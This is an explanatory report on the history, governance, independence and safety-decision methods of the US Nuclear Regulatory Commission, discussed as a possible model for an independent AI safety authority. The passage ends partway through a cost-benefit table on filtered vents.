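# The Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent for an independent AI safety authority

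## What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is and how it was insulated

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the United States federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power and the civilian use of radioactive materials. Congress created it in 1974, and it began work in January 1975. A company needs an NRC license to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. The agency also oversees research reactors, nuclear fuel plants, the transport and storage of radioactive waste, and the radioactive sources that hospitals, universities and factories use. Five commissioners head it and decide by vote. The law gave them fixed terms and some protection against dismissal, which made the NRC an insulated agency, meaning that the elected government cannot freely direct or dismiss its leaders. This insulation is why the NRC now comes up in debates over who should regulate artificial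 intelligence (AI).

The agency has its headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, and four regional offices. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $971.5 million, with 2,802 full-time posts, according to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. Fees from the companies it regulates were to cover about 84 percent of it, but Congress decides each year how much the agency may spend. Staffing was lower than the budget allowed. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 projected the equivalent of about 2,453 full-time staff for the year. In the first nine months, 357 people had left and 72 had joined.

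An NRC web page dated October 2026 lists 94 commercial power reactors at 56 sites in 28 states, producing about 19 percent of the country's electricity. These figures are probably about five years old, because the same page describes an April 2021 shutdown as still to come. A few reactors have closed since then and two new ones have started at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, so the total has changed little.

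### The Atomic Energy Commission and its two duties

Before the NRC, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) handled almost everything nuclear in the American government. Congress created it in 1946 to run a government monopoly, and in 1954 opened the field to private companies. According to the NRC historian J. Samuel Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, the 1954 law gave the AEC three jobs: to continue the weapons program, to encourage private nuclear power, and to protect the public from the hazards of that power. He calls them "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The rush to develop nuclear power came more from fear that the Soviet Union or Britain would develop civilian reactors first than from any shortage of electricity. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, worried in 1955 that the new technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

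A proposed reactor in Michigan soon tested this combination. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it burns, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had much less experience with fast breeders than with ordinary water-cooled reactors. The proposal was the first to reach the licensing stage under the AEC's own program for demonstrating power reactors, so the AEC was judging the safety of a project it wanted to succeed.

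The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of outside experts, reviewed the plans. Walker writes that the committee told the commissioners in an internal report that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC withheld the report from the governor of Michigan and from the congressional committee that supervised the agency, according to the think tank Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review. The AEC eventually issued a conditional construction permit.

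The AEC tried to separate regulation from development internally. In 1961 it gave the regulators their own director, and in 1963 it moved them to a different location. But the Senate Committee on Government Operations, in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), still described the regulatory division as "weak and undernourished". The division employed 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 people. Regulation received 3.8 percent of the AEC's budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors in 1969 and 14 percent in 1974, while the number of plants in operation, under construction or planned rose from 104 to 247. The AEC's commissioners had a far larger development program to run, and they left the daily work of regulation to the director.

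By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies, according to the NRC's *Our History*. Safety was only part of the motive. President Nixon had proposed the reorganization in June 1973 largely to bring energy research together in one agency, and the energy shortage later that year made the plan urgent. The Senate Committee on Government Operations explained that the administration's bill would have renamed the AEC and kept its regulatory division intact. The committee rewrote that half of the bill to require political balance among the commissioners and give the regulator its own research office. The AEC's safety research took place mostly in laboratories that belonged to the development side, and the committee considered the separation incomplete as long as the regulators could only evaluate other people's research.

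President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The act abolished the AEC and divided its work between two agencies. The NRC took over licensing and regulation. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the laboratories, the weapons work and the development of new energy technology, and in 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

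### What the 1974 Act put in place

The provisions on the NRC, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, call it an "independent regulatory commission" without defining the phrase. The commission's independence therefore has to come from the rules on who serves on it and on what terms.

The president nominates the NRC's five members, and the Senate must consent to each. Every member has one vote and full access to the agency's information, and a majority of those present decides. The NRC is therefore a collegial commission, whereas the same Act put energy research under a single administrator. The president also designates the chairman and can replace them at any time, but a former chairman remains a voting member.

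Members serve overlapping five-year terms. The first five members received terms of one, two, three, four and five years, so one seat has come up every summer since. A president who only fills expiring seats cannot appoint a majority until the third summer in office. Anyone who takes over a seat mid-term serves only the remainder, which keeps the rotation intact. The statutory section does not let members stay on after their terms end, so a seat can sit empty until the Senate confirms someone. David Wright's term ran out on June 30, 2025, and the Senate did not reconfirm him until July 28. The commission needs three members present to do business, so a president or a Senate that left enough seats empty could stop it from acting.

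At most three commissioners may belong to the same political party. The cap keeps a president from filling all five seats with party colleagues, but the other two members can be independents rather than members of the opposition. In February 2026 the commission had three Republicans and two Democrats. Members may hold no other job or business while they serve. The Senate committee had also wanted the commission to include people with expertise in reactor safety, health science and environmental science, but the section that now governs membership requires no such expertise, only US citizenship.

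NRC members also have removal protection, meaning that the president can dismiss them only for causes stated in law. The statute allows a member to be "removed by the President for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which does not include disagreement over policy. The same three grounds have applied to members of the Federal Trade Commission since 1914, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions*. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid dismissal on any other ground.

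The U.S. Code allows the President to remove members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which sets the terms of interstate electricity and gas sales, "only for" the three causes. The NRC's clause omits the word "only", which leaves room to argue that Congress never meant the list to be complete. In 1935, however, the Supreme Court treated the list in a similar clause as complete. The difference matters much less in practice since June 2026, when the Court ended the removal protection on which agencies of this kind had relied.

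### Four jobs and the people who do them

The NRC writes rules that apply to all facilities, issues licenses that set conditions for individual ones, inspects the licensed plants, and takes enforcement action when a plant breaks the terms. Enforcement ranges from a notice of violation to an order that shuts a reactor down.

The commissioners vote on rules and policy, issue orders to license holders and give the agency's final ruling in legal disputes. The NRC's staff of career engineers, scientists and lawyers does most of the technical work, which includes reviewing applications, inspecting plants and drafting rules for the commissioners. An executive director for operations manages the staff. The regional offices carry out the inspections, which came to about 6,800 hours for each reactor site in 2019, according to the NRC. Only the federal government regulates reactor safety, but the NRC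 shares the regulation of radioactive materials with the states. Around 2021, 39 states handled most of the country's materials licenses.

Two other bodies check the staff's work. The licensing boards, which the 1974 Act moved from the AEC to the NRC, are panels that hear objections to license applications. The ACRS also survived the split and still reviews reactor safety separately from the staff. Its advice does not bind the commissioners, as the Michigan case had already shown.

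A reactor that takes the traditional route needs two approvals, one to build and one to operate. The utility first submits an application describing the site, design, safety features and plan of operation. The staff and the ACRS review it separately, and a licensing board hears any dispute with outside parties, subject to review by the commissioners. Walker explains that the utility does not need final technical data at this stage. The agency may grant a construction permit if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant can operate at that site without undue risk to the public. The utility then builds the plant while it works on the open safety questions. Once the plant is complete and the agency finds that it fully meets the safety requirements, the utility receives a license to load fuel and start up. The license runs for 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. Companies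 may also apply for a combined license covering construction and operation, and since April 2026 a further set of rules, Part 53, has offered another path for advanced designs.

### Independence in law and in practice

The statute gives the NRC legal independence through its rules on commissioners' terms, party membership and removal. The agency's actual independence, meaning how freely it makes decisions in practice, can shrink even if the statute doesn't change.

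In 2025, the president fired a commissioner, and the White House began to review the agency's draft rules. Camacho (2026) found in *How the NRC lost its independence*, an E&E News article, that the commission appeared to have the same formal power as before. But three serving officials, speaking anonymously, told Camacho that it made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy, and sometimes at their direction. The administration presents the same changes as overdue reform.

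Former commissioners and senior staff voiced similar worries at a private meeting at Columbia University in February 2026. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarizes the meeting without naming the speakers. One participant pointed out that the removal clause had never been the only safeguard, because Congress also provided for staggered terms, the party cap, the quorum, majority voting and the agency's own power to make rules. Another said that the firing had chilled the whole agency and that commissioners might now be slower to push back against the White House. The participants were evidently attached to the NRC, but the two remarks are compatible. On the first speaker's reading, neither a president nor a chairman can adopt a rule that most commissioners reject, though that protection is of limited use if commissioners vote with their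 own dismissal in mind.

### Three complaints, and the interest from AI

An agency insulated from the president can still come under the influence of the industry it regulates. One long-standing complaint about the NRC is that it has drifted toward serving the nuclear industry, a problem known as regulatory capture. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, accused the agency of declaring safety problems "resolved" while plants kept running without the fixes. A second complaint is that the NRC is too cautious, and that its slow reviews and excessive requirements have kept companies from building reactors that would have been safe. The third is that the commissioners are not accountable enough, because nobody elects them and, until recently, no president could freely dismiss them for getting things wrong.

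The complaint that the NRC is too cautious has had the most success in Congress. Lawmakers told the agency to develop a new licensing path for advanced reactors in 2019 and to update its mission statement in 2024 (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026). The NRC now says it protects the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. This moves it a little closer to the AEC's dual role of promoting and regulating nuclear power, although the NRC still does not fund or build reactors. People disagree about whether regulation was the main obstacle to nuclear power. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry, told Camacho that the experiment now under way would show whether it was, or whether factors outside the NRC's control were responsible. Safety advocates point to cheap natural gas and a lack of financing.

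People who want a regulator for AI cite the NRC because it already has most of the powers they want. A nuclear plant needs its permission to operate, and the company has to show that the plant is safe. The NRC employs its own experts, sends inspectors into the facilities and recovers most of its costs from the industry. Some of these people propose an AGI safety board, a public authority with power to license, inspect or halt the most capable AI systems. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Such a board would face the AEC's problem from the start, since the governments regulating these systems would also want their own companies to build them first.

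## Who runs the agency: the chairman or the five commissioners

The NRC's chairman has one vote on rules and policy, like each of the other four commissioners, but also manages the agency, speaks for it and takes charge in an emergency. President Carter introduced this arrangement in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident had shown that nobody was clearly in command. It left some doubt about which decisions belong to the chairman alone, and thirty years later Chairman Gregory Jaczko tested the limits of his authority.

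### From staff paper to instruction

Most decisions begin with a paper in which the NRC staff recommend an action. The commission's secretary sends the paper to all five offices with a vote sheet, and the commissioners normally vote in writing without meeting. Under the NRC's *Voting* (2016), they can approve, disapprove, abstain or decline to participate, and can use the sheet to comment or propose something different. The deadline is ten business days for most papers, and generally 30 for proposed rules and 60 for final rules. The secretary compares approvals with disapprovals, and a commissioner who does not respond counts on neither side.

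A commissioner may like most of a paper but want part of it changed, so the secretary works out which changes have majority support and drafts a staff requirements memorandum, which tells the staff what the commission has decided. The commissioners have three business days to check the draft. The staff must follow the final memorandum and may not act on any one commissioner's vote. Final rules and rulings in legal disputes also require a short meeting, where the secretary reads out the result and the commissioners confirm it, usually by saying "aye" in unison.

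The NRC usually publishes the memorandum together with the individual votes, and its *Commission Voting Records* go back to 1997. For example, the *Commission Voting Record* (2026) for January 27, on changes to its reactor oversight program, includes each commissioner's vote sheet and comments.

The chairman does not fully control what the commission votes on. Any commissioner can send the others a memorandum asking for their views, and the secretary tracks the replies. The staff send some papers only for information, but under the NRC's procedures a single commissioner can turn one of these into a paper for a vote.

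A 2–2 commission vote normally defeats a request, and so does the lack of a quorum. When only three commissioners are in office, one can therefore block a decision by declining to participate. If the staff already have authority to act on a matter and only have to consult the commission first, they may go ahead after a tie.

A majority can change or waive these procedures at any time. It did so in August 2026 for the regulations the NRC was rewriting under Executive Order 14300, President Trump's 2025 order to overhaul the agency. The NRC's *Alternate Rulemaking Procedures for Finalizing Executive Order 14300 Rulemakings* (2026) set deadlines of 10 or 15 business days for 17 final rules, including the new framework for radiation protection. Commissioners could get two extra days on request instead of the usual five, and longer extensions required a majority.

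### Three Mile Island and the case for a single head

Written votes suit a rule that takes months to prepare. They are of little use in an accident that changes by the hour.

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. By the next afternoon, the plant's tanks held nearly 400,000 gallons of slightly radioactive wastewater and were close to overflowing. Two NRC officials, one at the plant and one in the regional office, told the operator they did not object to releasing the water into the Susquehanna River, since its radioactivity was within the NRC's limits. When the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, heard about the release, he ordered it stopped without knowing where the water came from. About 40,000 gallons had already gone into the river. The tanks were still nearly full, and after hours of discussion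 between federal and state officials, the release resumed shortly after midnight.

On Friday, NRC staff at headquarters misunderstood a radiation reading and advised Pennsylvania to evacuate people near the plant. The governor telephoned Hendrie, who told him that an evacuation was unnecessary. Later that day, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave.

Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. It found that the role of the five NRC commissioners was unclear, even to them. The large offices below them communicated poorly. Strict rules on licensing cases kept the commissioners from talking to some of their senior staff, and they worked in Washington while most of the staff were in the Maryland suburbs. The Kemeny Commission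 doubted that a group of five could manage an emergency, or even the agency in normal times.

The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency. The president would appoint the administrator, with the Senate's consent, for a substantial term that did not coincide with the president's own. But the president could dismiss the administrator at any time, so the position would have no removal protection. An oversight committee of up to 15 people would report to the president and Congress at least once a year. The ACRS, the panel of outside safety experts, would gain the right to intervene in licensing hearings and to demand a formal response from the agency.

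The NRC had also commissioned its own investigation, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. His report, published in January 1980, described an agency that hardly anyone was managing, and it too called for a single administrator.

### The 1980 reorganization

Carter decided to keep the commission and strengthen its chairman. The White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), a fact sheet from that March, said the change would clarify the chairman's duties as principal executive officer. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, supported this approach. Its *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980* described the NRC's first five years as complacent and blamed the commissioners for failing to set measurable goals or define their own role. GAO still considered a commission better than a single head at deciding policy, but it wanted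 a stronger chairman for daily operations.

The commission opposed the plan. John Ahearne, who had replaced Hendrie as chairman, told a congressional committee that the commission expected the plan to worsen its organization and produce "friction and distrust" (*Statement of John F. Ahearne*). He added that he disagreed with his colleagues. The commissioners who made this prediction stood to lose power, but the dispute over Jaczko later bore out part of it.

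Carter sent Congress an amended version of the plan in May. Under *Amendments to Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (Carter, 1980), the chairman would have to delegate staff appointments and daily administration to the executive director for operations but would remain responsible for both. The House rejected a resolution to block the plan, which took effect later that year.

The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) lists the commission's powers and transfers all others to the chairman. It divides the main powers as follows.

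| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Policy, most rulemaking, orders and legal rulings | The commission, by majority vote |
| Whether a doubtful matter belongs to the commission | The commission, by majority vote |
| Top officials, such as the executive director, the general counsel and the head of reactor regulation | The chairman proposes an appointment and the commission approves it; any member can propose a dismissal, which the commission must also approve |
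| Most other staff | The chairman, through the executive director |
| Budget requests and major reorganizations | The chairman proposes and the commission decides |
| Spending within the approved budget | The chairman |
| Public statements and the offices for press and Congress | The chairman |
| Emergencies at licensed facilities | The chairman |

The power in the second row matters most in a dispute, because a majority of the commission can use it to take over a decision that the chairman regards as administrative. But the other commissioners can use it only if they know the decision is coming. Before 1980, the directors of reactor regulation, materials safety and research reported directly to the commission. The plan made them report to the executive director, who reports "for all matters" to the chairman. The commissioners therefore learn much of what they know about the agency through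 an official who works for the chairman.

To offset this, the plan makes the chairman and the executive director responsible for keeping the commission "fully and currently informed". It also keeps the general counsel, the licensing boards and the ACRS reporting to the commission as a whole, and lets any employee go directly to a commissioner if the agency is neglecting a critical safety or security problem. None of these provisions sets a penalty for a chairman who withholds information.

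In an emergency, the chairman can issue orders, set specific policies, advise the public and direct the response without a commission vote. The chairman must stay within the commission's existing policy guidelines, inform the other commissioners as far as conditions allow, and give them a full report afterward. According to the NRC's *Commission Responsibilities* (2016), the chairman alone decides when to declare an emergency.

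### The dispute over Gregory Jaczko

President Obama made Jaczko chairman in 2009. Jaczko was a physicist who had worked for Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, the leading opponent of a plan to bury the country's used reactor fuel at Yucca Mountain in that state. The NRC was reviewing the Department of Energy's license application for the site, which the Obama administration wanted to abandon.

In October 2010 Jaczko told the staff to close the technical review. Key parts of it were nearly complete, according to Government Executive's *IG report criticizes NRC chairman over Yucca Mountain decision process* (2011). Congress had not yet passed a budget for the new fiscal year, and Jaczko treated the closure as a spending decision, which the 1980 plan gives to the chairman. His critics considered it a policy decision, which would have required a vote.

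After a seven-month investigation, the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, reported in June 2011 that Jaczko had expected his colleagues to see the closure as a policy matter and had strategically controlled what he told them. The report also described how Jaczko treated people who disagreed with him. Deseret News' *NRC chief hid information, IG says* reported that he often lost his temper, and that several people had told investigators he would try to win support by threatening to withhold foreign travel or to contact the Obama administration.

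It is less clear whether he broke the law. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, summarized the report as finding that Jaczko may have acted within his authority but kept information from the other commissioners. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Nuke chief hid information about Yucca* reported that the inquiry had found no instance of lawbreaking. A week later, at a U.S. House hearing on the report, Republicans pressed Bell on the duty to keep colleagues fully informed. Bell agreed that Jaczko had not done so but would say only, "It's wrong." His assistant Joseph McMillan went further, saying one could conclude that the conduct was contrary to the intent of the statute, according to the News Tribune's *IG NRC chief wrong mislead commissioners*. The fairest reading of the report is probably that Jaczko had the authority to make his decision but failed in his duty to tell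 his colleagues about it.

Jaczko said the findings confirmed that he had acted lawfully and within his powers as chairman, though he admitted to losing his temper. According to Fox News' *Probe says U.S. nuclear boss misled colleagues*, the inspector general's office also found no evidence that Obama or Reid had directed him. Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, still called Jaczko "a bully" and promised closer scrutiny in *Issa Statement on Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspector General Report* (2011).

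By then Jaczko and his critics were also quarreling over the Fukushima accident. After the tsunami of March 11, 2011 disabled the plant's cooling systems, Jaczko directed the NRC's response and recommended that Americans within 50 miles leave the area. He later told Congress that he had been using his emergency powers. His critics objected that he had never formally declared an emergency or told his colleagues that he was using these powers. They also doubted that the powers applied, because the NRC neither licensed nor regulated Fukushima. The 1980 plan covers an emergency at a facility "licensed or regulated by the Commission", and the NRC regulation reproduced by FindLaw refers to emergencies "involving an NRC Licensee". Jaczko maintained that he had stayed within his authority. Acting quickly made obvious practical sense, since Americans near the plant needed advice, but his critics had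 the better argument on the wording of the plan.

Congress left the emergency powers in place but required more disclosure. A December 2014 law, now in the U.S. Code, requires a chairman who begins to use them to notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day and explain why. The chairman must then report to the committees weekly until he or she gives up the powers.

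In October 2011 the four other commissioners, two Democrats and two Republicans, wrote to William Daley, the White House chief of staff. They accused the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, of bullying career staff, withholding information and disregarding the will of the majority. He replied that they misunderstood the chairman's role and were less protective of public safety than he was. His supporters in Congress, including Representative Edward Markey, saw the complaint as an attempt to slow the safety reforms he wanted after Fukushima. House and Senate committees questioned all five in December, and Jaczko denied bullying anyone. He announced his resignation in May 2012, about a year before his term was due to end, and left in July when his successor, Allison Macfarlane, took over.

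Jaczko and the other commissioners did disagree about safety. In February 2012 the commission voted 4–1 to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Jaczko dissented because the license did not bind the company to make the improvements that the NRC expected to require after Fukushima. But the disagreement is not enough to explain the letter. Commissioners from both parties signed it, and the inspector general had already documented similar behavior by Jaczko in a dispute unrelated to Fukushima.

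### Comparing a commission with a single administrator

A single administrator can act faster than a commission, which is a serious advantage in an accident, but the NRC has had a single commander for accidents since 1980. For ordinary decisions, the difference in speed is smaller than it seems, because a majority of commissioners can shorten the commission's own deadlines, as it did in August 2026. Members who disagree then have less time to study a rule and persuade the others.

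A single administrator is also easier to hold responsible for a failure. The Kemeny Commission had trouble establishing what the five commissioners were supposed to do, and the 1980 compromise only partly solved this. When Jaczko closed the Yucca Mountain review, the argument was partly about whose decision it had been. That question would not have arisen under a single administrator, but there would also have been no colleagues with a legal right to the information he was withholding.

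A five-member commission has a clear advantage over a single administrator in recording dissent. In the Vogtle licensing decision, every member's vote was public, and so were the chairman's reasons for opposing the license. An administrator's advisers may disagree just as strongly without leaving a public record. The stronger Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the Kemeny Commission proposed would have supplied some public criticism, but its members would have been part-time advisers with no vote on the outcome.

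Commissions can deadlock. At the NRC, a tie vote usually preserves the status quo, which can mean leaving a safety problem alone or refusing a company's request. Where the staff have authority to proceed after a tie, the decision passes to officials who ultimately answer to the chairman. An agency run by a single administrator avoids tie votes, although the post can still be vacant.

The two designs differ most in how easily a president can control them. An administrator who serves at the president's pleasure has to consider the president's wishes on every rule and policy, and the president has to persuade or replace only that one person. With a commission, a president has to win over at least three people, some of whom a predecessor may have appointed. Contested licenses would have been an exception to the administrator's control under the Kemeny Commission's proposal. Hendrie pointed out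 in *Effects of Implementing Presidential Commission's Recommendations on NRC and the Nuclear Industry* that the agency would no longer have a five-member commission to make the final decision in its legal cases. The Kemeny Commission wanted an appeal board to have the last word on license applications, with no further appeal to the administrator.

People have proposed abolishing the five-member commission for opposite reasons. The Kemeny Commission thought the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. In 2025 City Journal cited the Kemeny report in calling for a new agency "fit for a nuclear resurgence". A single administrator could carry out either program more easily than five commissioners could, so the design's appeal to each side depends a good deal on whether that side expects to choose the administrator.

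### The president's choice of chairman

Even with a commission, the president has strong influence through the choice of chairman. Under the U.S. Code the chairman holds that position "during the pleasure of the President", so the president can give it to another member without showing cause or removing anyone from the commission. Carter replaced Hendrie with Ahearne this way after Three Mile Island. Hendrie stayed on as a commissioner, and Ronald Reagan made him chairman again in 1981. President Trump has also changed the chairman since returning to office. By January 2026 the previous chairman, David Wright, was serving as an ordinary member under Ho Nieh.

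The 1980 plan made the president's power to choose the chairman more important by giving the chairman more authority. A new president can choose a different chairman on the first day in office, without waiting for anyone's term to expire. The new chairman immediately supervises the executive director, prepares the budget request, proposes candidates for senior posts and speaks for the agency. Adopting a rule or dismissing the executive director still requires a majority vote of the commissioners, so a chairman without allies can change the agency's priorities and management much more easily than its regulations.

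The commissioners cannot remove their chairman. In 2011 the other four commissioners wanted a change in how Chairman Jaczko ran the agency. Although they could outvote him on any question of policy, they had to take this complaint to the White House. President Obama could have demoted him immediately without giving a reason, but kept him as chairman until he resigned seven months later.

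## How the commission decides how safe is safe enough

The Atomic Energy Act requires nuclear plants to give "adequate protection" to public health and safety, but Congress never defined "adequate", so the NRC's commissioners decide how much protection is enough. If they find a measure necessary for adequate protection, plants must adopt it whatever it costs. If a measure would only make an adequately safe plant safer, the NRC can normally require it at an existing plant only when the benefits justify the cost.

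### Adequate protection and the backfit rule

Most disputes over this line concern plants the NRC has already approved. GAO described a backfit as a new or amended regulation, or a new staff interpretation of one, that the NRC imposes after approving a plant's construction.

The first backfit rule, from 1970, let regulators require changes that gave "substantial, additional protection". By 1985 the Kemeny Commission had complained that the rule did not make the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement, and an NRC task force had blamed the staff's backfitting for costing consumers billions of dollars. The NRC then adopted a rule under which the benefits of a backfit had to justify its costs. Changes needed for adequate protection were exempt, but the NRC said it would still weigh costs when raising the standard of adequate protection.

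The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington, which struck it down. Mikva (1987), writing for the court in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, read the Act as having two tiers. The NRC must secure adequate protection, and it may not consider costs when deciding what that standard requires or applying it to a plant. The agency may also demand more than adequate protection, and it may use strict cost-benefit analysis when it does. The Act's safety standard mentions only health and safety, and the court found nothing in the Act's history to suggest that Congress wanted costs considered. The court also cited the reasoning in a 1973 AEC-era decision that a plant is "no safer because it is needed".

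The advocacy group won only in part, because it had wanted the court to bar the NRC from considering costs in any backfit decision. The NRC issued a clearer rule in 1988, and the same court upheld it the next year, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

The 1987 ruling barred the commissioners from considering cost when they decide what counts as adequate protection, but it did not set the standard. Mikva wrote that adequate protection is "not a self-defining concept" and almost certainly does not mean zero risk. Engineers can nearly always make a plant a little safer, and they usually stop because of cost. The commissioners need another basis for stopping, and the Act does not provide one. In practice, the NRC presumes that a plant that follows its regulations is adequately safe, and the commissioners use their judgment when something new comes up. The current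 backfit rule lets them redefine adequate protection at any time without a cost-benefit analysis.

A backfit that goes beyond adequate protection must substantially increase safety, and that increase must justify the costs. The commission has allowed the staff to use qualitative arguments as well as calculations, which leaves considerable room for disagreement.

### The safety goals and their arithmetic

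In 1986 the commission adopted numerical safety goals for acceptable risk. For an average person within one mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For an average person within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. Many industry commenters had argued for 1 percent instead.

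The policy statement "was not a regulation", as the NRC puts it, so a plant does not violate its license just by missing the goals. The goals mainly influence backfit decisions, because the staff use them to judge whether an increase in safety would be substantial.

To turn the percentages into limits, the NRC used round figures for ordinary risks. Each year accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans, and cancer kills about 2 in 1,000. One-tenth of one percent of those risks is 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer. Nobody can measure risks this small directly, so engineers work with two limits on events at the plant:

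- Damage to the reactor core should happen no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.)
- A large release of radioactivity before the neighbors have had time to leave should happen no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years.

A reactor that just meets both limits should also meet both goals. NRC studies from around 1990 suggest that, in a bad case, a large early release would give an average person within a mile about a 3 percent chance of prompt death. The yearly risk is then 1/100,000 × 3/100, or 3 in 10 million, which is below the goal of 5 in 10 million. For cancer, a bad case is a melted core inside a containment building that has failed, which would give an average person within ten miles about a 0.4 percent chance of a fatal cancer. The yearly risk is then 1/10,000 × 4/1,000, or 4 in 10 million, which is a fifth of the goal.

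These are risks to one person. If all 94 American reactors were exactly at the core damage limit, about one core would be damaged per century, on average.

### How the NRC calculates the risk of an accident

Core damage is too rare for engineers to estimate its frequency by counting past cases, so they use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how often each chain of failures would lead to an accident and what harm the accident would do. The first full such study for nuclear plants was the Reactor Safety Study, which the AEC began and the NRC published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it.

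An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. Suppose a plant loses its connection to the electricity grid once in 20 years, both emergency generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and workers then fail to restore power soon enough 1 time in 10. This path leads to core damage once in 200,000 years (1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/10). Analysts add the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage to get the total for the plant.

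The probabilities at the branches often come from fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its possible causes. Two generators might both fail because of separate faults, such as a dead battery in one and a closed fuel valve in the other. If each generator fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are unrelated, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But if contaminated fuel also disables both 1 time in 1,000, a double failure becomes about 11 times as likely. An analyst who overlooks a shared cause can make a plant look much safer than it is.

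The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. That accident began with a small leak of cooling water, which the operators mistakenly made worse. The method's reputation improved somewhat afterward because the study had identified both small leaks and human error as important.

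The NRC kept its older approach, defense in depth, alongside the calculations. According to the NRC, an early draft of its safety policy described risk estimates as "not yet sufficiently precise" to use as more than a supplement. Defense in depth puts several barriers between the fuel and the public: metal cladding around the fuel, a sealed cooling system and a containment building. If one barrier fails, the others should still hold.

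The estimates also depend on who makes them. A Union of Concerned Scientists critique (2019, but probably written some years earlier) compared the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which have the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, and recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two. Some risks are missing altogether, such as sabotage and terrorism, which the NRC's main risk study of boiling water reactors after Fukushima leaves out.

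Meltdowns have been more frequent than the NRC's core damage limit. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown in about 4,000 reactor-years, or one in about 7,000 if Fukushima counts as one accident. The United States has had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, or two counting the fast breeder in Michigan, where some fuel melted in 1966. There are too few cases to prove that the estimate for a particular plant is wrong. Chernobyl's design was also very different from American ones, and owners have improved their plants since 1979. Still, the record is a good reason to be cautious about estimates far below the historical rate.

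### Which Fukushima measures the commission required

The Fukushima tsunami was more than 14 meters high and disabled most of the plant's electrical power, according to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). A shared cause of failure like this can make a risk calculation inaccurate. An NRC task force concluded in July 2011 that American plants posed no imminent danger, but made 12 recommendations.

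In March 2012 the commission issued three orders. One required every plant to be able to cope indefinitely without its permanently installed sources of alternating current, so owners bought portable pumps and generators. Another applied to the 31 American boiling water reactors with two older types of containment, one of which was also used at Fukushima. Their owners had to install reliable vents to relieve pressure and help prevent core damage. The commission imposed both orders as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not need to show that they were worth the cost. The third order required reliable water-level gauges in the pools that hold used fuel, and for this one the commission granted an exemption from the backfit rule instead.

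If the core had already melted, opening a vent could save the containment building but would also release radioactive material. A filter could catch much of it. The NRC staff treated filters as an improvement beyond adequate protection and compared their costs and benefits in *Evaluation of Options*, a 2012 analysis.

They estimated that a filter would reduce the public's expected radiation dose by 8.2 person-rem per reactor-year. Person-rem are individual doses, measured in rem, added up across a group. The staff valued each person-rem at $2,000 and assumed the reactor would run for another 25 years. They discounted future benefits at 3 percent a year, so 25 years of benefits were worth 17.6 times one year's. The benefit to public health was therefore 8.2 × $2,000 × 17.6, or about $290,000 per reactor. The full comparison per reactor was as follows.

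| | Best estimate: severe accident once in 50,000 reactor-years | Accidents ten times as frequent |
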